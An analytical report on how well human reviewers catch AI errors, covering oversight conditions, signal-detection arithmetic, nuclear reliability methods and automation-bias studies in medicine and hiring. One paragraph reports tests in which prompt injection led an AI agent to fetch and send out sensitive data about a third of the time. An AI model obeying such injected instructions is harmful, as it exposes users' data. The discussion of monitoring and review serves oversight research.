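A claim can fail for reasons that a hit rate alone would not explain. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to be effective at reducing risk:

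- **Causal power.** She can do something that makes a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of the people affected.

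Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT agent to order a water filter for her fridge. The agent picks one made for a similar fridge and asks her to confirm the purchase. She has strong causal power because she can refuse before any money leaves her account, and in OpenAI's tests the agent always asked for confirmation before making financial transactions.

She is less able to tell whether the purchase is right. She can see the product and the price, but whether the filter fits depends on a model number printed inside the fridge. Unless the agent shows that number beside the list of compatible models, she has to get up and look. Even if she reads the confirmation request carefully, she could still approve the wrong filter.

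Self-control shouldn't be a problem for a single purchase. It becomes harder if she has handed over a long list of errands so that she can do something else, and the requests keep interrupting her. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They consider such oversight ineffective however willing the person is.

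Her intentions fit the task well because the money and the fridge are hers. They might fit less well if the agent were about to email a colleague's private details to a supplier, since she would want the job finished and someone else would bear the harm. A user who asked for something harmful fails this condition.

OpenAI's confirmation figures are therefore mainly evidence of causal power, because they show that the user gets a chance to say no. The most likely weakness in this example is that she may know too little when she answers.

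Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a reviewer who lacked the necessary information was not fully responsible for an error, even if she signed off on it.

The conditions are more useful for ruling claims out than for establishing them. The definitions rely on words such as "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately left vague so that the standard could vary with context. Often the only way to tell whether a reviewer had sufficient knowledge is to see whether she caught the errors, so a hospital or software company still has to measure whether its reviewers catch errors.

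### Optimistic assumptions

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, collects assumptions that organisations make about oversight and cases where those assumptions proved wrong. Several of the cases come from public bodies acting as deployers.

One assumption is that staff can override the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined their level of support. Advisors had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

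This arrangement would have satisfied a rule that required only a right to intervene. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) sees the same weakness in current American policy. States such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are adopting measures that include impact assessments and human review. Spatola calls this real progress, but objects that policymakers often check whether officials can technically step in rather than whether they are in a position to scrutinise the output.

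Another assumption is that overseers will want to find errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and in theory had the power and understanding to stop wrong ones. But according to the EDPS, their targets put the volume of notices ahead of accuracy, and many staff processed notices without proper review.

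Organisations also assume that an overseer who is present can act. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. She was present, and Watch Mode can verify little more than that about a user.

The assumption most relevant to the FDA's criterion is that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. This suggests that developers should test their explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones. It doesn't show that the FDA's approach fails, because the FDA asks for much fuller information, including the limits of the data.

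The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate flawed assumptions, so they can't show how often oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues describe the wider research as mixed and point to studies in which operators did identify a system's errors.

### One layer among several

Developers can reasonably reply that review is one layer among several and doesn't have to catch everything. OpenAI tells users on a help page that ChatGPT agent's safeguards, which also include refusals and monitoring for prompt injection, don't eliminate all risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls model alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended, the company's "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. The EDPS also regards oversight as one of several complementary measures.

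This reply holds when other layers address the same risk and stop cases that the reviewer would miss. Prompt injection is the best example. In one of OpenAI's 2025 tests, attackers tried to make ChatGPT agent fetch sensitive data and send it out. The agent resisted only 67% of the time, leaving the rest for the monitors and the user to catch. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in a 2026 test, against 96.23% for its predecessor. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a user who sometimes approves a bad request does less damage when few attacks reach her.

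The reply is weaker for an agent's ordinary mistakes. A better model makes fewer of them, but the two safeguards that OpenAI listed for ChatGPT agent both depend on the same person, so both can fail at once if that person is distracted. The people paged about Astra aren't an independent safeguard either, because they depend on the monitor to alert them.

Having several layers can also lead people to take less care with each one. The EDPS warns that organisations may put off thorough testing because they expect human checks to find the defects. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations with confidence.

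Under the FDA's criterion, human review can replace another safeguard, the agency's oversight of medical devices. Software that meets all four criteria is not a medical device, so that oversight doesn't apply to it. A hospital can still run its own checks, but the clinician may be reviewing recommendations from a product that the FDA has never assessed.

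## How much risk can a reviewer remove?

A reviewer removes risk by catching wrong outputs and adds some by overriding correct ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying how well people do this by treating review as a task of detecting errors in the AI's output. They draw on signal detection theory, which psychologists use when people must decide from imperfect evidence whether something, such as a faint light, is there.

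### Hit rate, false-override rate and response bias

The hit rate covers only what a reviewer does with wrong outputs. The false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects or changes. A risk assessment needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected every output would have a perfect hit rate but leave no correct outputs to use.

Langer and colleagues separate two factors that determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives. Two doctors with the same slight doubt about a drafted reply to a patient differ in response bias if one rewrites it and the other sends it. A doctor who can tell the draft is wrong because she has the patient's test results has better sensitivity.

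If a hospital wants its doctors to catch more errors, telling them to be more suspicious will mainly shift their response bias. They will reject more wrong drafts but also more right ones. To improve their sensitivity, the hospital has to give them something that helps them tell wrong drafts from right ones, such as the test results.

### Errors that remain after review

Let N be the number of outputs, p the share that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-override rate. Then:

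**Errors after review = N[p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f]**

The term p(1 − h) covers the wrong outputs that the reviewer misses, and (1 − p)f covers the right ones that she spoils.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 5% of them are wrong. A doctor who corrects 80% of the 50 wrong drafts and never makes a correct one wrong leaves 10 errors. If she also makes 5% of the 950 correct drafts wrong, she adds 47.5 errors on average, for an expected total of 57.5, which is more than the 50 wrong replies patients would have received without review.

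This arithmetic assumes that the doctor fixes every error she catches and that every false override makes a right answer wrong. Neither assumption is quite true. If she catches 80% of the errors but only 90% of her corrections are right, she fixes 72% of the wrong drafts and leaves 14 errors. When she rewrites a good draft, the result is usually still good, so for the total to be accurate, f should include only the changes that make an output wrong. An edit log isn't enough to calculate f, because someone has to judge whether each edit made the output wrong.

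The formula also uses a single hit rate for all outputs. Real hit rates vary with the reviewer, the kind of error and the working conditions, and they may fall when errors become rare.

### The break-even point

Review starts to do more harm than good when the reviewer spoils more right outputs than she fixes wrong ones. The break-even point is where the two are equal, so that ph = (1 − p)f. Rearranging gives:

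**Break-even f = ph / (1 − p)**

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.95, or about 4.2%. The doctor fixes 40 drafts, so the review becomes counterproductive if she spoils more than 40 of the 950 right ones.

The limit gets tighter as the AI improves. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a doctor who still catches 80% of errors fixes eight drafts in every 1,000 and has 990 correct ones to leave alone. Review then adds more errors than it removes if the doctor spoils more than about 0.8% of the correct drafts. If 0.1% of drafts are wrong, the limit is about 0.08%. A review step that clearly helped with an older model can therefore make a newer model's drafts worse, even if the reviewers are as good as before. A hospital that upgrades its drafting tool should recalculate the benefit of review.

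The students in Skitka's flight-simulator experiment came close to this limit. At their hit rate of 47%, the limit was going wrong on 6.4% of the events where the aid was right, and they went wrong on about 5.6%.

At the other extreme, errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review. If those figures are shares of notes, false overrides could hardly have mattered. A reviewer who fixed 60% of the faulty notes could have spoiled every good one and still left slightly fewer faulty notes than she started with (61.8%). The result is good evidence that people can clean up very poor output. It is much weaker evidence about review of a tool that is right 95% of the time, where most of the reviewer's chances to make a mistake come from drafts that need no correction.

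### How readily should a reviewer reject an output?

A reviewer with a given level of skill still has to decide how much doubt is enough to reject an output. In the standard version of signal detection theory, each output gives her some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. She rejects anything above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

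**d′ = z(h) − z(f)**

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the doctor who catches 80% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of right ones, d′ is about 2.5. If she moves her cut-off but her ability to tell right drafts from wrong ones stays the same, both rates rise or fall together. The table shows this for the same 1,000 drafts. Its last column counts each missed error as ten units of harm and each spoiled draft as one.

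| How readily she rejects | Hit rate | False-override rate | Errors missed | Right drafts spoiled | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Reluctantly | 56% | 1% | 21.8 | 9.5 | 31.3 | 228 |
| Moderately | 80% | 5% | 10 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 147.5 |
| Readily | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | 190 | 192.5 | 215 |

If missing an error and spoiling a correct draft are equally bad, the doctor does best when she is reluctant to reject, even though she then catches little more than half of the wrong drafts. If missing an error is ten times as bad, she does best with the moderate cut-off. An assessor who looked only at hit rates would choose the cut-off at which she rejects most readily, which is wrong in both cases.

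How much weight to give false alarms and misses depends on the work. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* points out that in pill dispensing, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. A pharmacy can therefore reasonably accept many false alarms. In recruitment the two errors are closer in weight, because a recruiter who wrongly overrides a good ranking may deprive a qualified applicant of a job.

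### When one missed error outweighs the rest

Some wrong outputs are also more harmful than others. Suppose 48 of the 50 wrong drafts each contain a small mistake, such as an outdated phone number, and the other two contain advice that could put a patient in hospital. If each small mistake counts as one unit of harm and each dangerous one as 100, the total is 248 units.

A doctor who catches 40 of the 50 flawed drafts has a hit rate of 80%. If the ten drafts she misses all contain small mistakes, she has removed 96% of the harm. If she misses both dangerous drafts and eight with small mistakes, she has removed only 16%. A hospital that reports a single hit rate can't tell these outcomes apart, so it should measure the rate separately for errors that would do serious damage.

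That may be difficult, since dangerous errors are usually a small fraction of the total and a few months of records might contain only a handful. The hospital can plant known errors among the outputs, called seeded errors, as one way around this, because it can choose how many of them are dangerous.

### Why two reviewers are not two independent barriers

Adding a second reviewer is an obvious way to catch more errors. Suppose a second doctor checks every draft the first has approved, and each misses 20% of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, the second doctor catches 8 of the 10 errors the first missed, leaving 2 of the original 50.

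But one competent reader has already missed the errors in those ten drafts, so they are probably harder than average to spot. Suppose that 25 of the 50 wrong drafts contain obvious errors, which every doctor catches, and 25 contain subtle ones, which each doctor misses 40% of the time. Each doctor still misses 20% overall. The first misses ten drafts, all with subtle errors, and the second misses 40% of those, which leaves four. That is twice as many as if their misses were independent, even though the doctors never spoke to each other.

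The two doctors' errors can overlap further if the second looks less carefully because a colleague has already approved the draft, or if both are reading a record that is missing a test result. If the second doctor misses 60% of the 10 errors the first missed, 6 remain. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member made no measurable difference.

Nuclear engineers have quantified this problem for decades. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is a 1983 method for estimating how often operators will make mistakes. It has five levels of dependence between one human failure and the next, and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives an equation for each, where k is the chance that the second person would fail if the first failure had no influence. The table applies these equations to the two doctors,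 with k = 0.2.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second doctor also misses | Result for k = 0.2 | Errors left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% | 2.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31% | 3.1 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% | 6 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

The analyst has to decide which level of dependence applies, and SPAR-H, a simpler method that uses the same equations, has rules for this. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US nuclear regulator, includes the rules in its worksheets. Two failures by the same crew, close together in time and in the same place, count as completely dependent, so the second check does not reduce the estimated risk. If a different crew acts at a different time, the dependence is normally low. In a series of checks, a third failure counts as at least moderately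 dependent and a fourth as at least highly dependent, which prevents an analyst from reducing the estimated risk to almost zero by adding more checks.

Yang and Park note that the THERP handbook gave no documented technical basis for the strength of each dependence level in its equations and recommended revising the values when data became available, but the field has used them unchanged for more than four decades. They tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, on a scale where THERP's "high" level is 50%.

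That suggests that dependence can be strong, but the data are limited. For six of the eight pairs, the estimate rests on a single student who failed both actions. Every listed pair includes at least one such double failure, which pushes the estimates up. The pairs also concern successive steps in running a plant, not one person checking another. So 60% is a sensible figure for testing a two-reviewer claim, but it was not measured in doctors. Newer guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also calls for analysts to explain which factors make the later failure more likely.

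A second reviewer can also add false overrides. If each doctor independently rejects 5% of the 950 correct drafts, and either one's rejection is enough to change a draft, together they will reject about 93. The EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification requires both people to confirm a match. This protects people against false matches, but it also lets either reviewer reject a correct one.

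### How nuclear and chemical plants credit human action

THERP and SPAR-H are methods of human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task so that engineers can include those failures in a plant's risk model. The basic unit is the human error probability, which in SPAR-H starts at 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies it by factors for the working conditions, including time, stress, complexity, training, procedures and the quality of the interface.

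If we treat checking a draft as a diagnosis in SPAR-H, a doctor in ordinary conditions would miss 1% of errors. Having barely adequate time, which SPAR-H defines as about two-thirds of the normal amount, would multiply that rate by 10, and a moderately complex case would double it. The doctor would then miss 20% of errors, the same as in the worked example.

Little experience or training adds another factor of 10. The product is now 2, which is impossible for a probability, so SPAR-H applies a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable. With P₀ as the starting probability and M as the product of the multipliers:

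**Adjusted probability = P₀M / [P₀(M − 1) + 1]**

With P₀ = 0.01 and M = 200, the doctor would miss 67% of errors. If she had too little time to do the job at all, SPAR-H would put her chance of failure at 100%. The words "clinician reviews every draft" could describe any of these situations.

Copying these probabilities into a hospital's hazard log would be a mistake. They describe reactor crews, who usually have alarms and written procedures to alert them to problems, whereas a fluent but mistaken draft gives no such warning. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong recommendations when the right answer was on the screen, so 1% looks very optimistic as a starting point. Hospitals could usefully adopt the practice of writing down the conditions a reviewer needs and reducing the credit given to review when those conditions are missing.

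Human reliability analysis does not give credit for a check simply because a second person is present. In one exercise from Kelly and Boring's course, a supervisor reads out an emergency procedure while an operator carries it out, and the analysis treats their errors as moderately dependent. Students have to explain why one step might get no credit for recovery, which is the chance that someone notices and corrects the mistake.

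Chemical plants often use a different method, layers-of-protection analysis. An engineer estimates how often a dangerous fault will occur, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. This calculation is valid only if the safeguards are independent. An operator's response to an alarm can count as a safeguard, but only for a limited reduction in risk, and only if the alarm still works after the original fault and the operator has enough time and knows what to do. Even a tenfold reduction would be a strong claim for a reviewer of AI outputs, who would have to catch 90% of the harmful outputs and cause no harm by wrongly overriding others.

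Even a person who watches a system directly, without waiting for an alert, may not be fully independent of its automated alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a human and an automated monitor as two noisy, partly correlated channels. In this model, the alarm threshold that works best for the automated monitor alone is not the best one for the pair, so a developer should tune the alarm together with the people who will respond to it.

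### A result that depends on an assumed success rate

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to show how the assumed success of human review affects a policy conclusion. It examines payment errors in SNAP, the American program that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year for some states.

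One remedy is to have experienced staff check cases before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood compared three ways to direct these checks. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors. In the second, a language model reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies for a reviewer to confirm or dismiss. The third combines the two, so reviewers check the flags in order of risk and then search cases that have no flags.

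Chohlas-Wood assumed that the language model, which looks for the caseworker's mistakes, flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the file, and that checking a real flagged error leads to a correction 80% of the time. Together, these rates mean that review fixes 64% of the detectable errors. The second rate measures how often the reviewer corrects a caseworker's mistake rather than how often the reviewer catches a wrong AI output, but it affects the share of errors removed in the same way. Both rates are assumptions that seemed plausible, not results from a trial.

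The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6% would get below it.

| Real flagged errors that reviewers correct | AI flags alone | AI flags and risk scores | Risk scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 | 25 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 | 25 |

The combined approach gets more jurisdictions below the threshold than risk scores alone at the assumed 80%, but fewer at 60%. This is because reviewers in the combined approach don't search a flagged case for anything else, so an error they fail to correct stays in the payment. The District of Columbia narrowly misses the threshold under the main assumptions, since it needs to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars and the combined approach eliminates 55%.

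The cost comparison depends more on how often reviewers succeed at an ordinary check, in which they have no flag to guide them. Chohlas-Wood assumed a 50% success rate, at which using risk scores alone typically costs about seven times as much as the combined approach. At 80%, the ratio falls to 2.8. A state that already has very good reviewers would therefore gain much less from the AI than the main result suggests.

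The general conclusion is more robust than the sevenfold figure. In every variation that Chohlas-Wood tried, the combined approach cost less in most of the jurisdictions where both methods reached the target. The assumption about which kinds of error the AI can detect mattered more than the one about human success. Changing it moved the result for AI flags alone from 14 jurisdictions to 27, compared with the range of 17 to 21 in the table.

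But these results all leave out false corrections. Chohlas-Wood assumed that one flag in five is false, and that a false flag takes five minutes of the reviewer's time and does no other harm. Out of 100 flags, 80 would be real and the reviewer would correct 64 errors. If she also accepted a quarter of the 20 false flags, and the caseworker then changed those payments, five households that had been getting the right amount would get the wrong one. Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that measure how accurately reviewers resolve flags in their normal work, and those pilots would also need to count false corrections.

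## How often do people accept a wrong AI output?

In several recent experiments, health professionals accepted between a third and two-thirds of the wrong AI outputs that researchers showed them. The figure depends heavily on the task and also on what the researchers compared, so two studies that seem to disagree may be measuring different things.

### What planted-error experiments measure

In the standard experiment, researchers plant errors in AI advice and count how often people act on them. Participants have to work out for themselves what the right answer is in each case and which advice is wrong, as Skitka's students did in the flight simulator.

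In an invented example, a doctor working alone gets 70% of cases right. She gets 85% right with correct AI advice and 50% right with wrong advice. A study that compared wrong advice with correct advice would report a gap of 35 points, which shows how strongly the advice sways her, but 15 of those points are the help she gets from correct advice. A study that compared wrong advice with no advice would report a gap of 20 points, which is the harm the wrong advice does.

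Researchers can also count how often the reviewer accepts wrong advice. If all her mistakes match the AI's, she accepts wrong advice half the time. That count includes cases she would have got wrong on her own.

For a hazard log, the percentage of wrong outputs the doctor accepts matters most, because accepting an unsafe reply harms the patient whether or not the doctor would have made the same mistake unaided. Subtracting this percentage from 100% gives her hit rate, the share of wrong outputs she catches. For a hospital deciding whether to use the tool at all, the comparison with doctors who receive no AI advice matters more.

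In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted each examination before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). A study that compared only those two conditions would have reported a difference of 18.2 points, nearly four times the overall drop caused by wrong feedback. Settling on an answer before seeing the AI's may have made participants harder to sway.

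### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

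Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference material and could also choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

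The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment.

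These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained a planted error. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole drop came from the other three. The physicians shown the errors would then have scored about 62% on those three cases, 23 points below the control group. Their first-choice diagnosis would have been wrong in about 38% of them, against 9.5% in the control group. These estimates are rough because the bad advice may also have made physicians distrust the good advice, in which case some of the drop came from the unaltered cases.

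Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Physicians who never looked at the recommendations can't have been misled by them, so the effect on those who did look was probably larger than the average across all participants.

However, the control group received correct advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that advice gave them. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, Qazi and colleagues could not measure how much the flawed advice harmed physicians' performance compared with working alone. They also couldn't tell whether the training helped, because everyone had received it, but they did show that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy on 72 physicians.

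The sample was small, and the results cover only 44 of the 50 people listed as enrolled in the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*. If the missing six were unusually careful or careless, including them could have changed the result somewhat, though probably not enough to remove a difference this size.

A larger German study, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler task. It had 223 physicians and nurses judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). They first judged images unaided, then judged images that came with an AI recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. The analysis covers 1,338 decisions.

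The main result is an odds ratio of 10.0. The abstract describes participants as "ten times more likely" to decide correctly when the recommendation was correct, but the ratio compares odds, not probabilities. For example, someone who judges 60% of images correctly despite wrong advice has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 15 to 1, or about 94% correct, which is a big improvement but only about 1.6 times the original rate.

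An earlier paper by the same group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), is more useful for estimating how often people accept wrong advice. It covers 210 nurses and physicians who did the same task. Each saw six images with recommendations, three of them wrong. On average, participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. Subgroup averages ranged from 29% to 46%.

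The researchers removed time pressure, heavy workload and complicated software, so none of these can explain the result. But they told participants to expect recommendations without mentioning that some might be wrong, and a hospital would be unwise to introduce a tool that way. The 39% also includes people who would have misjudged the image on their own, which happens often when a question has only two possible answers.

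In the 2026 study, adding the AI had no clear overall benefit or harm compared with working unaided, possibly because the gains from correct recommendations and the losses from wrong ones largely cancelled out. In the earlier paper, half the recommendations were wrong, which would be too high an error rate for most products. A tool that was right 95% of the time would probably have helped these nurses and physicians overall, even if they still accepted four in ten of its mistakes.

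### Errors in drafted messages

Reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients is closer to the human review that hazard logs describe, because the doctor receives a finished reply and decides whether to send it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

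Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, 66.6% of four faulty AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed a problem involving a child.

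Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent a given faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that used its edit logs to show that physicians read the drafts would count that group as careful reviewers.

Besides omissions, most physicians also missed the medication name, which was visible in the draft. Even so, 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

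In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, doctors who caught one error in three would leave about 33 in the messages that patients receive, not counting any good drafts they made worse. A hospital with reviewers like these would probably struggle to justify cutting a likelihood score from 3 to 1.

The figures are imprecise because the study had only 20 physicians and four errors. If 13 of 20 people miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%. A different set of four errors might also have produced quite a different average. But even a 43% miss rate would be high for the only check on a draft before it reaches a patient.

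### Unfair recommendations

A biased recommendation is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. A recruiter who sees one good candidate ranked above another has no reason to object. The bias shows up only across many such choices, so researchers look for it in people's overall pattern of selections.

In one hiring experiment, people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites this result. The comparison with choices made without AI is fairly strong evidence that the AI caused the bias in people's choices, although 90% was the highest rate, not the average.

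The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, according to the centre's own account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

Overall, the staff followed the advice in 55% of cases. An earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), describes them as having "largely ignored AI advice". The two descriptions are consistent if each decision was a choice between two people, since someone who ignored the AI would then agree with it about half the time.

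These professionals went against the AI in almost half of their decisions, but they did so equally often whether or not the system was discriminatory. In signal detection terms, they showed no sensitivity to the difference between the systems. The experiment doesn't give an exact hit rate, because some of a discriminatory system's recommendations are fair. An employer could cite a 45% override rate as evidence that its staff were making their own decisions, but not that they were preventing discrimination.

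Changing the AI did more than human review. EU Policy Lab reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. This finding supports the priority that Article 9 of the AI Act gives to design.

Some evidence from real recruitment is more favourable to human involvement. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed nearly 59,000 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of them works. For each vacancy, an algorithm suggests candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can assess those suggestions and then search for more people, or skip the suggestions and only search.

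Kaya and Bogers compared how often men and women with relevant qualifications were selected. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the algorithm's, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions first and then searched for themselves.

The recruiters could not have corrected for gender directly, because the system hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. They could also add other people if they found the suggestions too narrow, which most reviewers cannot do. Someone asked to approve a ranking can only accept it or object. This suggests that an employer worried about bias might do better to have recruiters search for candidates themselves than approve a finished list.

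The study wasn't randomised, however. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, often based on how hard the job was to fill and its sector. The vacancies where they looked may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the balance of men and women.

People can also bring unfairness back into a fair output. Kaya and Bogers mention an earlier study in which an AI produced gender-balanced lists of candidates, whom people then assessed. Gender bias shrank in some professions but persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences. A hazard log that lists human review as a mitigation for discrimination should also list this risk.

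### Results from working clinics

Doctors at work may behave differently from doctors in an experiment. Tao, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of automation bias in a randomised trial at two busy hospitals in western China and found none (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026).

The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. About two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot on a phone for three or four minutes before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes when patients had not used it.

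If the doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale, their clinical notes for those patients should have differed from their other notes. Tao and colleagues tried to tell the notes apart by content and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not directly adopt what the AI had written.

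The study is decent evidence about whether doctors copied the chatbot's reports. Graders rated the reports as considerably more complete and appropriate than the doctors' notes, so doctors who copied from them would probably have written visibly better notes. But copying was also difficult, because the researchers had doctors read each report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the record.

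The trial provides much less evidence about whether the doctors would have caught a mistake. Nobody planted any errors, and the available doctors' notes conflicted with the chatbot's report at most about 8% of the time. Between about a quarter and a third of the notes were missing, depending on the part of the record. If a doctor and a chatbot usually reach the same diagnosis, the doctor's notes will look much the same whether she works it out herself or defers to the report. Measuring error detection would require studying the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

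Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines often print an automated reading of the heart trace. In an older study that *Black Box Warning* recounts, clinicians accepted a quarter of the readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The clinicians caught about 75% of the wrong readings, a far higher share than the physicians with the drafted messages caught. This may be partly because a clinician who doubts an ECG reading can look at the trace itself, while a physician who reads a plausible message about a stomach virus has to think of ketoacidosis unprompted.

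*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafted messages, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent. Doctors who answer real patients are evidently more selective than those in the simulation, who sent 35% to 45% of drafts unedited, but how many errors they catch is still unknown.

### Do planted errors give realistic rates?

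Several features of these experiments could make people look worse at catching errors than they are. The patients are usually invented, so a mistake harms nobody. A doctor in practice may know the patient and remember that this child has diabetes. The nurses and physicians in the wound study saw a photograph and could not examine the patient.

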